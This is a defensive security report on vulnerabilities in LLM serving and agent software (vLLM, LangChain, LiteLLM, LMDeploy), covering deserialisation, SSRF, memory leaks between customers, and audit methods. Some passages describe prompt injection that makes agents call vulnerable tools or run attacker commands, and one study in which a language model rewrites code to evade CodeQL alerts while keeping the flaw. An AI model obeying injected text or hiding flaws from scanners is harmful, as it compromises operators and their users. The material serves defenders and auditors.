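CVE-2025-68664, a LangChain flaw from December 2025, let attackers turn data into objects without pickle or `eval`. LangChain, a widely used set of libraries for building agents, saves its own objects as dictionaries with a special key, `lc`. The saving function did not mark ordinary data containing this key as data, so LangChain rebuilt it as an object on loading. According to the advisory, attackers would likely supply such data through metadata in model responses, which a prompt can influence. They could then read secrets from environment variables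 and create objects from a set of approved classes. LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of its core package.

LangGraph, from the same family, had a deserialisation flaw that doesn't depend on model output. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2574* (2026), LangGraph's cache could fall back to pickle by default before version 4.0.0 of the `langgraph-checkpoint` package. Only applications whose developers had turned caching on were at risk. The record scores the flaw at 6.6 and rates the privileges an attacker needs as high.

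#### What prompt injection adds

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the text as an instruction. It lets outsiders reach functions they can't call themselves. Someone with an API key for a vulnerable vLLM server could exploit the Qwen3-Coder parser directly by asking the model to repeat a chosen value in a tool call. An outsider could try the same thing by putting the request on a web page that the agent reads. Keeping the server on a private network would not prevent this.

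Prompt injection can run code only where the software already allows it, as `eval` in the parser and the filter in Semantic Kernel did. Once the developers had repaired those, the same injected text was only an unusual argument, not code. Prompt injection also gives the attacker no rights beyond those of the program that runs the code. It is little use against most of the pickle flaws, because they require particular bytes on a particular socket, which a model that writes text into tool calls normally can't send.

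An attacker whose injected text fails can usually try again with different wording, whereas removing the call to `eval` makes every attempt fail.

Users want coding agents to run code that the model wrote, so there is no faulty function to remove. Auditors instead check which files, credentials and parts of the network that code can reach. Prompt injection alone can be enough for an attacker to run code through these agents, and how much harm the attacker can do then depends on the sandbox.

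### What each defence leaves open

Formats that can only describe data are the strongest defence where they fit. Safetensors, a format for model weights, consists of a header that lists each array's name, type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. Loading it doesn't call any functions named in the file. But it covers only the weights. All four of the vLLM flaws worked through the configuration, so a repository whose weights were all in safetensors could still have exploited them. JSON is also safe to read, but a program can add its own rules for turning parts of it back into objects, as in LangChain's flaw, and those rules need an audit too. A safe format also doesn't prevent memory corruption in the code that decodes images and audio.

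With an allowlist, the program accepts only named types or functions. This suits cases where the data must select behaviour, as with activation functions. The check must run before loading, unlike LMDeploy's, and must be ordinary code that Python can't leave out. Everything on the list must be harmless whatever arguments an attacker supplies. Expressions are hard to check this way, as Semantic Kernel's filter suggests, because a language as flexible as Python offers many routes to the same function. A short list of types, like LMCache's, is much easier to check.

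Sandboxing limits what hostile code can do if it runs. It's the only defence here that also covers flaws nobody has found yet. Its weakness is that a useful program needs access to something. A vLLM process in a container still holds the model, its API key, the Hugging Face token and every customer's prompts, and it can often reach the other model servers. Sandboxes can also have flaws, as LiteLLM's did, and Semantic Kernel's file-copying function was designed to cross the sandbox boundary. An auditor should list what is inside the sandbox, and every function that crosses its boundary, before relying on it much.

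Signing and pinning address a different risk, which is that the files change. A signature lets the operator confirm who published a model and that nobody has altered it since. Pinning requests one exact revision, so later changes to the repository don't arrive unnoticed. Neither shows that the code is harmless, because a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model and a pinned revision may have been harmful from the start. In the nested-configuration flaw, pinning the first repository also didn't necessarily pin the second.

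For the lamp shop, the easiest improvement is to stop the model server from downloading anything. The developers can fetch the model on a separate machine that holds no other secrets, check that the weights are safetensors files, and delete any Python files the model doesn't need. They can then copy the folder to the model server, block its access to Hugging Face and remove the token. vLLM then couldn't download malicious code from a second repository, and the folder would hold no Python for it to run by mistake. The January flaw would still have mattered if the developers had kept a Python file that they thought the switch had disabled. They should therefore also run vLLM 0.22.0 or later, which fixes all four flaws and the Host header bypass.

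## Hostile media, outbound fetches and memory shared between users

Even if its model file is safe, a model server can be attacked through the files its users send. A server that accepts only text does little with a message before passing it to the model, but one that accepts images, audio and video has to decode compressed files first, usually with old libraries written in C or C++. In those languages, a wrong length can make a program write outside the memory it reserved. If the server also accepts web addresses, anyone who can send it a message can make it open connections from inside the private network. When a customer pastes a link to a photo, the lamp shop's model server opens a connection to fetch the file and then decodes it.

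### A video that could run commands

vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 let a stranger run commands on the server by sending it a link to a malicious video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) scores the flaw at 9.8. The attack combined a leaked memory address with a fault in a video decoder.

The leak came from how vLLM handled errors from Pillow, the usual Python image library. When Pillow can't recognise a file, its error message includes the memory address of the object that holds the file's bytes, and vLLM returned that message to the client. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses each time it starts, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). An attacker who can corrupt memory then has to guess where anything useful is, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. According to NVD, the leaked address cut the number of guesses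 from 4 billion to about 8.

vLLM decoded video with OpenCV, which contains its own copy of the media library FFmpeg. The fault was in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that a video can use for its frames. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the decoder keeps brightness and colour in separate areas of memory, and the colour areas are smaller. The file itself states which data belongs in which area. The decoder followed that statement without checking that the data would fit, so a malicious file could overflow a small area and overwrite whatever lay next to it. This is a heap overflow, named after the heap, the region where a program keeps data it creates while running. By choosing what to overwrite, an attacker could redirect the program to commands of their own.

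MITRE's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000* (2025) described FFmpeg's flaw on 9 September 2025, almost five months before vLLM's advisory. It gives the flaw a score of 7.2 and rates the attack as complex. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the combined attack as simple, partly because the leaked address makes it more reliable. vLLM got FFmpeg through OpenCV, so a list of installed Python packages wouldn't have shown it.

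Only servers running a video model were vulnerable to the full attack. The lamp shop's model takes images and audio, so a customer could probably have obtained the address but could not have reached the faulty decoder.

#### Why the API key didn't help

By default, vLLM requires no key. If the operator set one, an attacker could still send the video to `/invocations`, a route for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker. It leads to the same model functions as the `/v1` routes, but vLLM doesn't check the key there.

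The route is still among the paths that vLLM's security guide lists as needing no key, along with `/classify`, `/score` and, on some servers, `/update_weights`, which can change how the model behaves. The guide recommends a reverse proxy that allows only chosen paths. The shop's gateway probably needs only the chat route, so a proxy could block everything else.

#### The routes that the fix missed

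Version 0.14.1 of vLLM included a newer OpenCV and a function that strips memory addresses from error messages. The maintainers had added that function on 9 January 2026, at four points in the code for the OpenAI-compatible routes. Six days later they added routes compatible with Anthropic's API, but these routes did not strip addresses from error messages. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) records that the researcher Kai Aizen later found five places where the code returned unfiltered error messages. The newest were in code for real-time speech that the maintainers had reorganised in May.

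vLLM also had a general error handler that applied the filter, but FastAPI calls such a handler only for errors that a route hasn't already caught. The Anthropic-compatible routes caught their own errors and wrote their own replies. The speech code used WebSockets, whose messages never pass through that handler.

The incomplete fix, CVE-2026-54236, affects versions up to 0.23.0. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in its packages, lists the test release 0.23.1rc0 as the first repaired version and gives the flaw a severity score of 5.3. The score seems fair because the leak alone runs no code. The leak would still help an attacker who found another memory flaw, and vLLM has had others. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists one from 2025, CVE-2025-62164, in which clients could corrupt memory through the arrays of numbers that vLLM accepts in place of a text prompt. A later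 entry in the same list describes the protection against this flaw as incomplete.

Aizen suggests cleaning every outgoing error at a single point, so that new routes are protected automatically. It is safer to send the client a fixed message with a reference number and keep the details in the server's log, because a filter removes only what its developers thought of. vLLM's filter left file paths and user names in some messages, which led to a separate advisory.

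### Addresses that customers choose

vLLM originally fetched linked media from any host. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) describes the resulting SSRF flaw, which lasted from version 0.5.0 until 0.11.0. In its example from llm-d, a system for running vLLM across a cluster, a malicious link could make vLLM call an internal management service and report a false figure for cache use. The cluster might then add or remove machines unnecessarily.

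The fix was a setting, `--allowed-media-domains`, that limits downloads to listed sites. Operators have to turn it on, and its check failed in several ways in the following months.

To apply the list, vLLM has to find the host name in each address, but it used one parser for the check and another for the download. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) explains that the two parsers followed different standards for web addresses and handled backslashes differently. An attacker could write an address that was parsed as an allowed site during the check and as an internal one during the download, an interpretation conflict like the Host header flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) lists 0.14.1 as the fixed version.

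The maintainers changed the check to use the same parser as the download. But vLLM had a second download function, for asynchronous requests, which used a third parser. That parser also treated the backslash differently, so the same trick worked again until version 0.17.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026). A more durable design would parse the URL once and use the resulting host for both the check and the download. The server could also check the IP address it is about to connect to, regardless of how the URL is written.

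Even a correct check protects only the code that uses it. vLLM's support for one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, fetched images and audio with its own code, which did not apply the list and could also read files on the server. NixOS's *CVE-2026-73560* gives vLLM 0.26.0 as the fixed version. An auditor should search the code for every function that opens a connection, including those written for a single model.

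#### Twelve hours after an advisory

LMDeploy had no check on image links until version 0.12.3. The Hacker News (2026) credits Igor Stepansky of Orca Security with finding the flaw, CVE-2026-33626.

The security company Sysdig put a vulnerable copy online as a decoy. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the advisory in its main database. The advisory had appeared on the project's own page three days earlier, so the attacker may have had longer to prepare. Sysdig found no published exploit but thinks the advisory contained enough detail to build one.

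The attacker sent ten requests to a decoy server in eight minutes. They used the image loader to try to reach the cloud metadata service, look for databases on the same machine and test whether the server could contact an outside site. They also tried an administrative function that disconnects machines in an LMDeploy cluster. This single session doesn't show how many real servers lost anything.

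The metadata service returns the credentials for the machine's cloud identity, as in Wiz's test of LiteLLM. Sysdig warns that machines with GPUs typically have broad permissions, which can cover stored models and training data and often allow access to other cloud accounts. An image loader is poorly suited to stealing these credentials, because they are text and the image decoder will probably reject them. Whether the attacker sees them depends on how the server handles the failed image. Using the loader to find open ports is easier, because a refused connection and an unreadable reply usually produce different errors.

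Unlike LiteLLM's pass-through routes, LMDeploy's loader can't bypass Amazon's newer metadata service, because it can't send the type of request needed to obtain a token. Sysdig therefore recommends making the newer version mandatory, which it rates as the most worthwhile single control. It also advises letting model servers connect only to model storage and logging.

That would block customers' photo links in the lamp shop. The shop could instead have customers upload photos to its own storage and allow only that storage's domain. It should also stop vLLM from following redirects, because an allowed site could otherwise redirect the server to an internal address. The gateway needs similar limits on outgoing connections, since it downloads the photo itself when it falls back to the commercial provider.

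### Small files that fill the memory

A decompression bomb is a small compressed file that becomes enormous when a program decodes it. vLLM's transcription route accepted audio files of up to 25 MB but did not limit the size of the decoded audio (CVE-2026-54233).

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026) gives the example of a 25 MB file in Opus, a compressed audio format, that holds about 8.7 hours of sound at a very low quality setting. vLLM stored every decoded sample as a four-byte number, which took about 5.7 GB, or roughly 230 times the file size. It then joined the decoded pieces into one array while the pieces were still in memory, which took about as much again. With other working memory, the peak reached 14.9 GB, about 600 times the file size. This figure is the server's peak memory use, although some summaries, including GitLab's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026), give it as the size of the decoded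 audio.

vLLM did have a 30-second limit on audio clips. It applied the limit after decoding, when the memory was already in use. The 25 MB limit had a similar fault, because vLLM read the whole upload into memory before checking its size. OSV's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) gives 0.24.0 as the version that corrected this.

The chat route used the same decoder, but the maintainers had not applied the limit on decoded length to that route. According to GitLab's list, a file of a few kilobytes sent through chat could expand to several gigabytes. The lamp shop's customers reach vLLM only through chat, so fixing only the transcription route would not have protected the shop.

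Some requests can stop a server even if they contain no file. Clients can set a temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and vLLM checked that this value was neither too low nor too high. NaN ("not a number") is neither, so it passed every check and could crash the process that runs the model. NixOS lists this as fixed in vLLM 0.23.1rc0.

vLLM's guide now describes these default limits:

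| What the limit covers | Default |
|---|---|
| One downloaded file | 256 MB |
| One decoded image | About 179 million pixels |
| One compressed audio file | 25 MB |
| Length of decoded audio | 600 seconds |
| Memory for decoded audio | 256 MiB |
| Memory for number arrays sent by a client | 2 GiB |
| Answers generated for one request | 16,384 |

An operator can disable the media limits by setting them to zero, so the auditor should read the values on the live server. The last default is far too high for a public service, and vLLM suggests 64 or 128. Each limit applies to one file or request, so the auditor has to multiply it by the number of files or requests the server handles at once. For example, forty audio files that each use the permitted 256 MiB need 10 GiB in total.

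vLLM used to let clients change how it loaded their media, for example by asking for more video frames. In one case in GitLab's list, 74 extra bytes in a request raised the server's peak memory from about 2.4 to 14.3 GB. vLLM now rejects such options unless the operator starts the server with `--trust-request-mm-kwargs`. That flag shouldn't be set on a server that strangers can use.

### When one customer's data reaches another

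Model servers are fast partly because they process requests in batches and reuse earlier results. Both methods put different customers' data close together in memory, where a small arithmetic error can mix one customer's data with another's.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) describes an error of this kind in vLLM's support for GGUF, a file format for models with compressed weights. vLLM expands these weights on the GPU. It reserved enough memory for the full result without clearing it, but stored the dimensions in a number type too small for very large arrays. The expansion code therefore received too small a size and filled only part of the memory. The rest still held earlier data, possibly from other customers' requests. The flaw affected versions 0.5.5 to 0.23.0.

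The leftover data would have been mixed into the model's calculations, so a customer would have seen only its effect on the answers. Recovering someone's text from those answers would probably be hard, and GitLab's record doesn't describe anyone doing it.

Another flaw in GitLab's list exposed data more directly. An integer overflow, again caused by a number too large for its type, could copy some or all of the first customer's answer into the reply to the last request in the batch, where the recipient could read it.

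#### Shared caches

vLLM keeps the KV cache from earlier requests and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. The later request then gets its first word sooner. A customer can exploit this by guessing how someone else's prompt begins, sending the guess and timing the reply (CVE-2025-46570). vLLM's guide cites research in which a match of just eight tokens, or a few words, was almost perfectly detectable. The measure used was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The attacker still has to guess the text, so the method works best on prompts that follow a known template with one unknown part, such as a name.

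To prevent this, a client can add a secret value called `cache_salt` to each request. vLLM then shares cached results only between requests with the same salt. On one route, vLLM left the salt out of the request it built after a tool call, so the results went back into the common cache. Agents make tool calls often, but a test with a single question and answer would have missed the fault.

Salting also reduces speed. The salt changes the label of the first block of text, and therefore the labels of all later blocks. If the lamp shop gave each customer a separate salt, vLLM would have to process the shop's standing instructions again for every customer, even though they contain nothing private. *CachePrune* (2026) finds that full isolation between users removes most of the benefit of caching. It proposes sharing the parts of prompts that aren't sensitive, which requires identifying the sensitive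 parts correctly.

Image caches have leaked data for a simpler reason, because two different images got the same label. According to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026010788*, vLLM once computed an image's label from its pixels but not its dimensions. A 30-by-100-pixel image could therefore get the same label as a 100-by-30 one, and a customer could get a result computed from someone else's picture (CVE-2025-46722).

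Clients can also supply their own label for a picture. If two customers use the same label, vLLM processes the first picture and reuses the result for the second. An attacker who guesses another customer's label can trigger this reuse deliberately, so vLLM's guidance is to use random labels. For every cache, the auditor should check who chooses the label and whether it includes the customer's identity.

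### Crashes against leaks

GitLab scores the audio bomb crash at 6.5 and the GPU leak at 5.4, so a team working strictly by score would fix the crash first. But *CVE-2026-53923*, from Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), scores the leak at 7.5. None of these scores reflects who shares a particular server.

When a hosting company serves several competing businesses from one copy of vLLM, leaks between requests should usually take priority over crashes. Staff notice a crash within minutes and can restart the server, but a leak may leave no trace, nobody can take the data back, and the hosting company may never find out which customers to warn. A crash matters more when one company uses the server for its own public documents, because a leak would expose little.

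How easily an attacker can trigger a fault also matters. Anyone with access could send the audio bomb, while the GPU leak needed a GGUF model with very large arrays. A hosting company that didn't use GGUF could reasonably have dealt with the audio bomb first. The batch flaw, which put one customer's answer in another's reply, would have been more urgent than either.

Crashes are also worse on shared servers, because one customer's request can stop the service for every customer. GitLab's list includes several flaws in which a single malformed request crashed the engine process. Extra copies of the server may not help, because a gateway such as LiteLLM retries a failed request on another copy, and the request that crashed the first copy could crash the second. The auditor should check how many retries the gateway allows and whether it retries after a lost connection.

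### Isolation and tests

vLLM's guide states that the software "does not provide isolation between tenants" that share a server process, and that salts reduce particular risks without changing this. It recommends a separate copy of vLLM for each tenant, meaning each customer whose data must stay apart. That is practical for a hosting company with a dozen business customers. It also limits a crash to the customer who caused it.

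The lamp shop can't run a separate model server for each customer. The server receives only the gateway's key, so the front end has to create a random salt for each customer and send it with every request. The gateway should refuse salts and picture labels from any other source. The auditor has to confirm that the salt reaches vLLM on every round of the agent loop. The auditor also has to find out how the commercial provider on the fallback route separates customers.

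Hostile media needs a different kind of isolation. The shop could decode each uploaded photo in a separate process with no access to secrets or the network, then save it again in a simple format before sending it on. An attacker who compromised the decoder could then reach very little, and vLLM would receive only files written by the shop's own software. The separate process also needs a memory limit, or a decompression bomb will exhaust the host machine's memory.

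On a test copy of the server, the auditor can:

- send a damaged image to every route and look for memory addresses or file paths in the replies
- send files just over each limit, by every route that accepts them, and watch the peak memory as well as the error
- put a harmless image on an internal address, send its link, and see whether the model can describe it
- send the same long prompt as two different customers and compare the time to the first word

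The last test can reveal a shared prefix cache, but no simple test will reliably find faults like the GPU leak or the copied answer. These faults appear only with particular array sizes or batches, so ordinary test requests may never trigger them. The auditor has to check the installed version against the advisories instead, and recommend separate servers where leaking one customer's data to another would do serious harm.

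## How auditors find defects and what each method misses

An audit method's coverage is the set of flaws it can find. Ordinary test requests, for example, don't cover vLLM's GPU leak. Programmers also use "coverage" to mean the share of a program's lines that a test runs, but a test can run every line of the lamp shop's order lookup without revealing that the ownership check is missing. A clean result is evidence only about flaws the method covers, and it is weak evidence if the method often misses them. Auditors should therefore record what they looked for and how, as well as what they found.

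### Reading the code

X41's expert found the flaw in Starlette while reading vLLM. Someone reading only Starlette would have seen careless code for rebuilding an address but no login check for it to defeat, while vLLM's key check would have looked correct on its own. InfoQ's *BadHost Vulnerability Exposes AI Agents, Evaluators, and LLM Gateways* (2026) quotes the discoverers' explanation that the flaw spans the web server, Starlette and the middleware, each of which behaves correctly in isolation. A human reader can connect the three by tracing the path value from the key check back to the header that altered it.

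Automated tools were unlikely to find this flaw. Version scanners look for published flaws, and this one had not been published. Anyone writing a search rule to catch it would have needed to know already that a client can falsify `request.url.path`.

Manual review can find almost any kind of flaw, but nobody can state its coverage exactly, because it depends on what the auditor knows and has time to follow. Auditors are also poor at spotting flaws that appear only when several requests overlap in a particular way. They can record which rows of the trust-boundary map they traced through the code, so the next auditor knows where to start.

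### Searching for patterns

Once someone understands a flaw, they can write a rule to find it in other projects. Semgrep searches for code that matches a pattern, such as middleware that reads `request.url.path`. CodeQL turns a program into a database and traces how data flows from a source (where an outsider's input enters) to a sink (an operation that can do harm with that input). X41 D-Sec found the Starlette weakness in several other popular projects through automated triage and published rules for both tools.

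*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories for command injection, SSRF and path traversal. For each suspicious code path, the system ran the server and had a language model write requests to an agent, revising them until a tool call reached the dangerous function or the attempts ran out. This confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have CVEs so far. In a comparison with two older tools, the system made no false reports and missed 7.7% of the flaws, while the older tools missed at least 63.8%.

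Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran CodeQL and other analysers on 222 MCP servers written in Python, and the tools flagged 191 of them (86%). This result is very different from Sun and colleagues' but compatible with it, because the two teams counted different things. Kumar and colleagues counted any warning that matched a catalogued weakness, whereas Sun and colleagues counted three kinds of flaw, and only when they had made the attack work. The share of MCP servers with an exploitable flaw probably lies in the very wide range between the two results.

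Sun and colleagues excluded authentication and deployment settings, so a server that let anyone call its tools could have passed their search. This limit is common. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), pattern-based rules can't detect missing authorisation checks or flaws in business logic. An auditor can write a rule that lists every FastAPI function with no login check attached. But no general rule can detect that an order belongs to a different customer, because that depends on how the shop defines ownership.

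Pattern searches also miss flaws they seem to cover. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, started from 172 flows of dangerous data that CodeQL had correctly reported in real JavaScript packages. They gave each alert to a language model and asked for a plausible maintenance change that kept the flaw. When the model had three attempts per flow, its changes stopped CodeQL from reporting 26.2% of the flows. When the same model tidied the same functions without seeing the alert, CodeQL still reported every flow.

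CodeQL relies on hand-written descriptions of how library functions pass data along, and these have gaps. The largest gap involved JavaScript's standard URL object. CodeQL tracked untrusted data into the URL's query but not into its path, which accounted for 43 of the 70 rewrites that hid a flaw. Adding a second and third analyser helped only partly, since 53% of the rewrites that all three could have examined evaded every analyser.

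Developers often treat a flaw as fixed once the alert disappears, and automatic repair tools use the same criterion. An auditor should instead repeat the original test against the repaired program.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer sends a program many automatically varied inputs and checks for failures. Most fuzzers corrupt one input at a time, which suits flaws like the one in vLLM's video decoder. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIEF, a fuzzer for faults that occur only when several valid requests overlap.

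GRIEF's input is a timed list of events, such as sending one request, sending another three milliseconds later, then canceling the first. GRIEF changes the timings, adds or removes events, and splices lists together. It keeps the lists that strain the server or make it behave oddly and varies those further.

The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM (versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0) and SGLang (version 0.5.10.post1), mostly with a very small Qwen model. In eight-hour campaigns, they found 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed 10, and two have CVEs. The study's breakdown by type covers only 13 of the 15.

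| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts another's stored results | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One request starves others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The server crashes or hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A busy server is sometimes slow, and a model's wording can vary, so GRIEF has to separate faults from noise. It replays each suspicious list with the randomness in the model's word choice turned off. If an answer changes, GRIEF finds the first token that differs and checks how likely the model considered each version during the replay. With *y* as the original token, *y′* as the replayed one and ε as a small tolerance, it dismisses the change as harmless if *y* was among the top candidates and

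log P(*y′*) − log P(*y*) < ε

A larger gap suggests that something other than the request altered the answer. For findings based on cache records, GRIEF requires the anomaly to recur in at least two-thirds of the reruns. The study counts a fault as confirmed only after the project's developers reproduce it.

The most serious finding, CVE-2026-7141, was a fault in how a server reused the KV cache. The researchers measured its effect by giving a larger Qwen model school arithmetic problems with known answers. For one problem, the model gave the correct answer, 87, when the problem was processed alone or alongside an ordinary request. When it was processed alongside a request that triggered the fault, the model answered 63 in all ten trials, in fluent prose and with no error message. Changing the text of the triggering request didn't change the wrong answers, so an attacker could corrupt another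 user's answer but apparently couldn't control what it said.

In a vLLM test, one client sent valid requests, one at a time, to a server that eight other clients were using. Those eight normally received their first token after about 12 milliseconds. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of their requests received a first token, typically after 19 seconds, and the server reported no error. GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes.

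A fuzzer detects only the failures its developers defined. GRIEF checks for crashes, stalls, changed answers and irregular cache records. If the lamp shop's agent returned another customer's order, the reply would be quick, well formed and the same every time, so GRIEF would not report it. GRIEF would also have missed the Host header flaw, because it sends only valid requests. The study did not cover servers spread over several machines, where many of the pickle flaws were.

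Auditors can ask a test copy of the model server questions with known answers, first with no other traffic and then under heavy mixed traffic, keeping the temperature at zero. Any answer that becomes wrong under load deserves investigation.

### Review with AI models

Wiz's researchers used Claude Code to search LiteLLM for defects, and other teams have since built auditing systems around language models. These systems seem particularly good at finding variants of the same mistake.

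*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents InfraScope, which takes a published flaw and has agents look for equivalents in other projects. One such flaw was in LLaMA-Factory, a model-training tool that loaded a file from a user-supplied location in a way that could run code. A similar tool, ms-swift, had the same flaw but passed the location through a typed command instead of a function call. InfraScope found the flaw in ms-swift, which a search that follows function calls would have missed.

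InfraScope started from 8 known flaws, examined 20 projects and reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real and 7 (23%) were false. That rate is workable if an auditor checks every report, but sending all 31 straight to volunteers would leave the checking to them.

*AgentLens* (2026) reports 44 vulnerabilities in five popular agent applications, all triggered in a running program. Confirming flaws this way removes most false reports, but it may also leave out real flaws that are hard to trigger.

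*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared language models with Semgrep on four web plugins, each with a known flaw. The models found three of the four flaws, with a detection rate of up to 63%. Semgrep's free rules found none, though they produced 19 other warnings. Four flaws are too few for a general ranking, and Semgrep might have found more with better rules.

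According to InfoQ, Anthropic's Claude Mythos missed the Starlette flaw even though it identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities elsewhere. InfoQ gives no details of any attempt to run the model on Starlette, so this is weak evidence about what such models can find, and even weaker evidence about later models. The discoverers' explanation suggests that auditors should give a model the code of the framework and the web server along with the application, because reviewing one repository at a time doesn't cover the three layers together.

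#### The load on maintainers

Someone has to read every security report, including the incorrect ones, and in open-source projects that person is often a volunteer. OSTIF writes that every open-source project is dealing with many such reports in 2026, but gives no figures.

For example, huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, lists five reports on its vLLM page from the last week of March 2026, all marked as duplicates or not applicable. Nothing shows that AI wrote any of them, and a duplicate may describe a real flaw. But someone still had to assess all five reports, which revealed nothing new.

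AI has been less help with repairs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of coding agent and model on flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. Sixteen of them repaired no flaws in at least one category. Newer models may do better. In the meantime, researchers can reduce the load on maintainers by reproducing a flaw before they report it, checking for duplicates, and attaching a tested fix.

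### Honeypots

Honeypots, or decoy servers, find no new defects in the auditor's own system, but they show which kinds of defect attackers are using.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoys that ran LiteLLM, LangChain, Langflow and other AI software. Attackers exploited two of LiteLLM's MCP flaws: an endpoint that accepted any token and a preview function that ran commands. They used the preview function to install a cryptocurrency miner and return a valid MCP reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed.

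Attackers also sent prompts designed to make agents run a command that contacted an address the attackers controlled. This contact showed them that an agent had run the command, even if they never saw its answer. Wiz saw the resulting commands but didn't capture the prompts, so it reconstructed their wording.

Some intruders read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory. Moving keys out of environment variables, as Microsoft advises, wouldn't have stopped them, because LiteLLM must hold a key in memory to use it. Others asked the model behind a gateway to name itself, which helps an attacker decide whether to steal the provider's key or use the model for free.

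Other decoys recorded heavy traffic. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the security company Pillar counted 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026 from a campaign to find exposed models and MCP servers and sell access to them. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to LiteLLM's guardrail tester between 15 April and 24 May 2026, each with a guessed master key and some Python code. Both figures are counts of attempts, and one attacker with a script can make thousands. A session against a decoy also doesn't show that anyone broke into a real server.

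Earlier decoys run by the monitoring company GreyNoise had detected no attacks specific to MCP by November 2025, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). Attackers may have become interested in MCP since then, but the decoys also differed, and the MCP attacks Wiz describes exploited mistakes in LiteLLM's code, not the protocol itself.

Honeypots miss attackers who recognise the decoy, attackers who choose a particular victim, and anything on a private network. They also can't record attacks on code that only one company runs, such as a lamp shop's order lookup.

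Decoys may be most useful for revealing when attacks happen. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that LiteLLM fixed the token flaw in April 2026 and that Wiz's decoys recorded its exploitation on 7 July. Operators who had upgraded promptly were safe from that attack. Wiz warns that attackers often study a fix as soon as it appears in the public code, before the flaw has a CVE, so operators who wait for the CVE may be too late.

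### Which defects recur most

In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa examined all 1,352 advisories that GitHub reviewed for PyPI packages between January and June 2026. Costa writes for Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability database. Advisories about AI tools rose from 16% of the total in January to 34% in June. Of the 347 AI advisories, 71% were rated high or critical, compared with 45% of the rest.

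Access-control failures made up roughly a third of the flaws in AI frameworks. They include missing authentication, missing authorisation, and missing ownership checks like the lamp shop's. In established web software, the most common flaw was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser.

Readers can compare Safety's count with three academic ones. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 GitHub advisories that mention language-model software. Dong and colleagues collected 251 public vulnerabilities before building InfraScope. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 24 validated flaws in MCP software.

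| Count | Period | Most frequent kinds of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Costa, AI tools only | January to June 2026 | Path traversal and missing authorisation (12% each) |
| Shifat and colleagues | January 2025 to January 2026 | Code injection (24), command injection (22), unsafe deserialisation (22) |
| Dong and colleagues, patterns shared by several projects | From January 2024 | Exhausting a model server's resources (16), access-control bypass (13), SSRF (11), unsafe loading of models (9) |
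| *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* | To February 2026 | Command injection, remote code execution, path traversal |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers grouped the flaws. The official catalogue lists missing authentication, missing authorisation and access to other people's records separately, and none of the three leads Safety's count by a clear margin. Access control comes first only when Costa adds them together. Shifat and colleagues ranked catalogue entries individually, which favours large single entries such as code injection. The counts also cover periods that barely overlap, so the mix of flaws may really have changed. Most of the flaws in all four counts are of kinds that have been known for a long time, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class specific to language models.

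Ma and colleagues gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities from 230 open-source AI components and found only 41 that had to be exploited through a language model. An auditor who tested only the model's behaviour would therefore have missed nearly all the vulnerabilities in the collection. Just over half of the 41 were critical, so ignoring the model's output would have meant missing some of the worst flaws.

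#### One project, 120 advisories

PraisonAI, the agent framework with authentication off by default, received 120 of the 347 AI advisories in Safety's count, including 38 on a single day. Many were written in the same style, with the flaw traced line by line, which suggests a systematic audit. Costa found that AI advisories still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June with PraisonAI excluded, so this project alone did not create the trend.

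Costa didn't publish the same check for the access-control share. PraisonAI supplied more than a third of the AI advisories, so if its flaws were unusual, the share for other AI tools could be quite different. The severity gap depends less on PraisonAI. Eighty-three percent of its advisories were high or critical, and removing them would lower the high-or-critical share for AI tools from 71% to about 65%, still well above the 45% for other packages.

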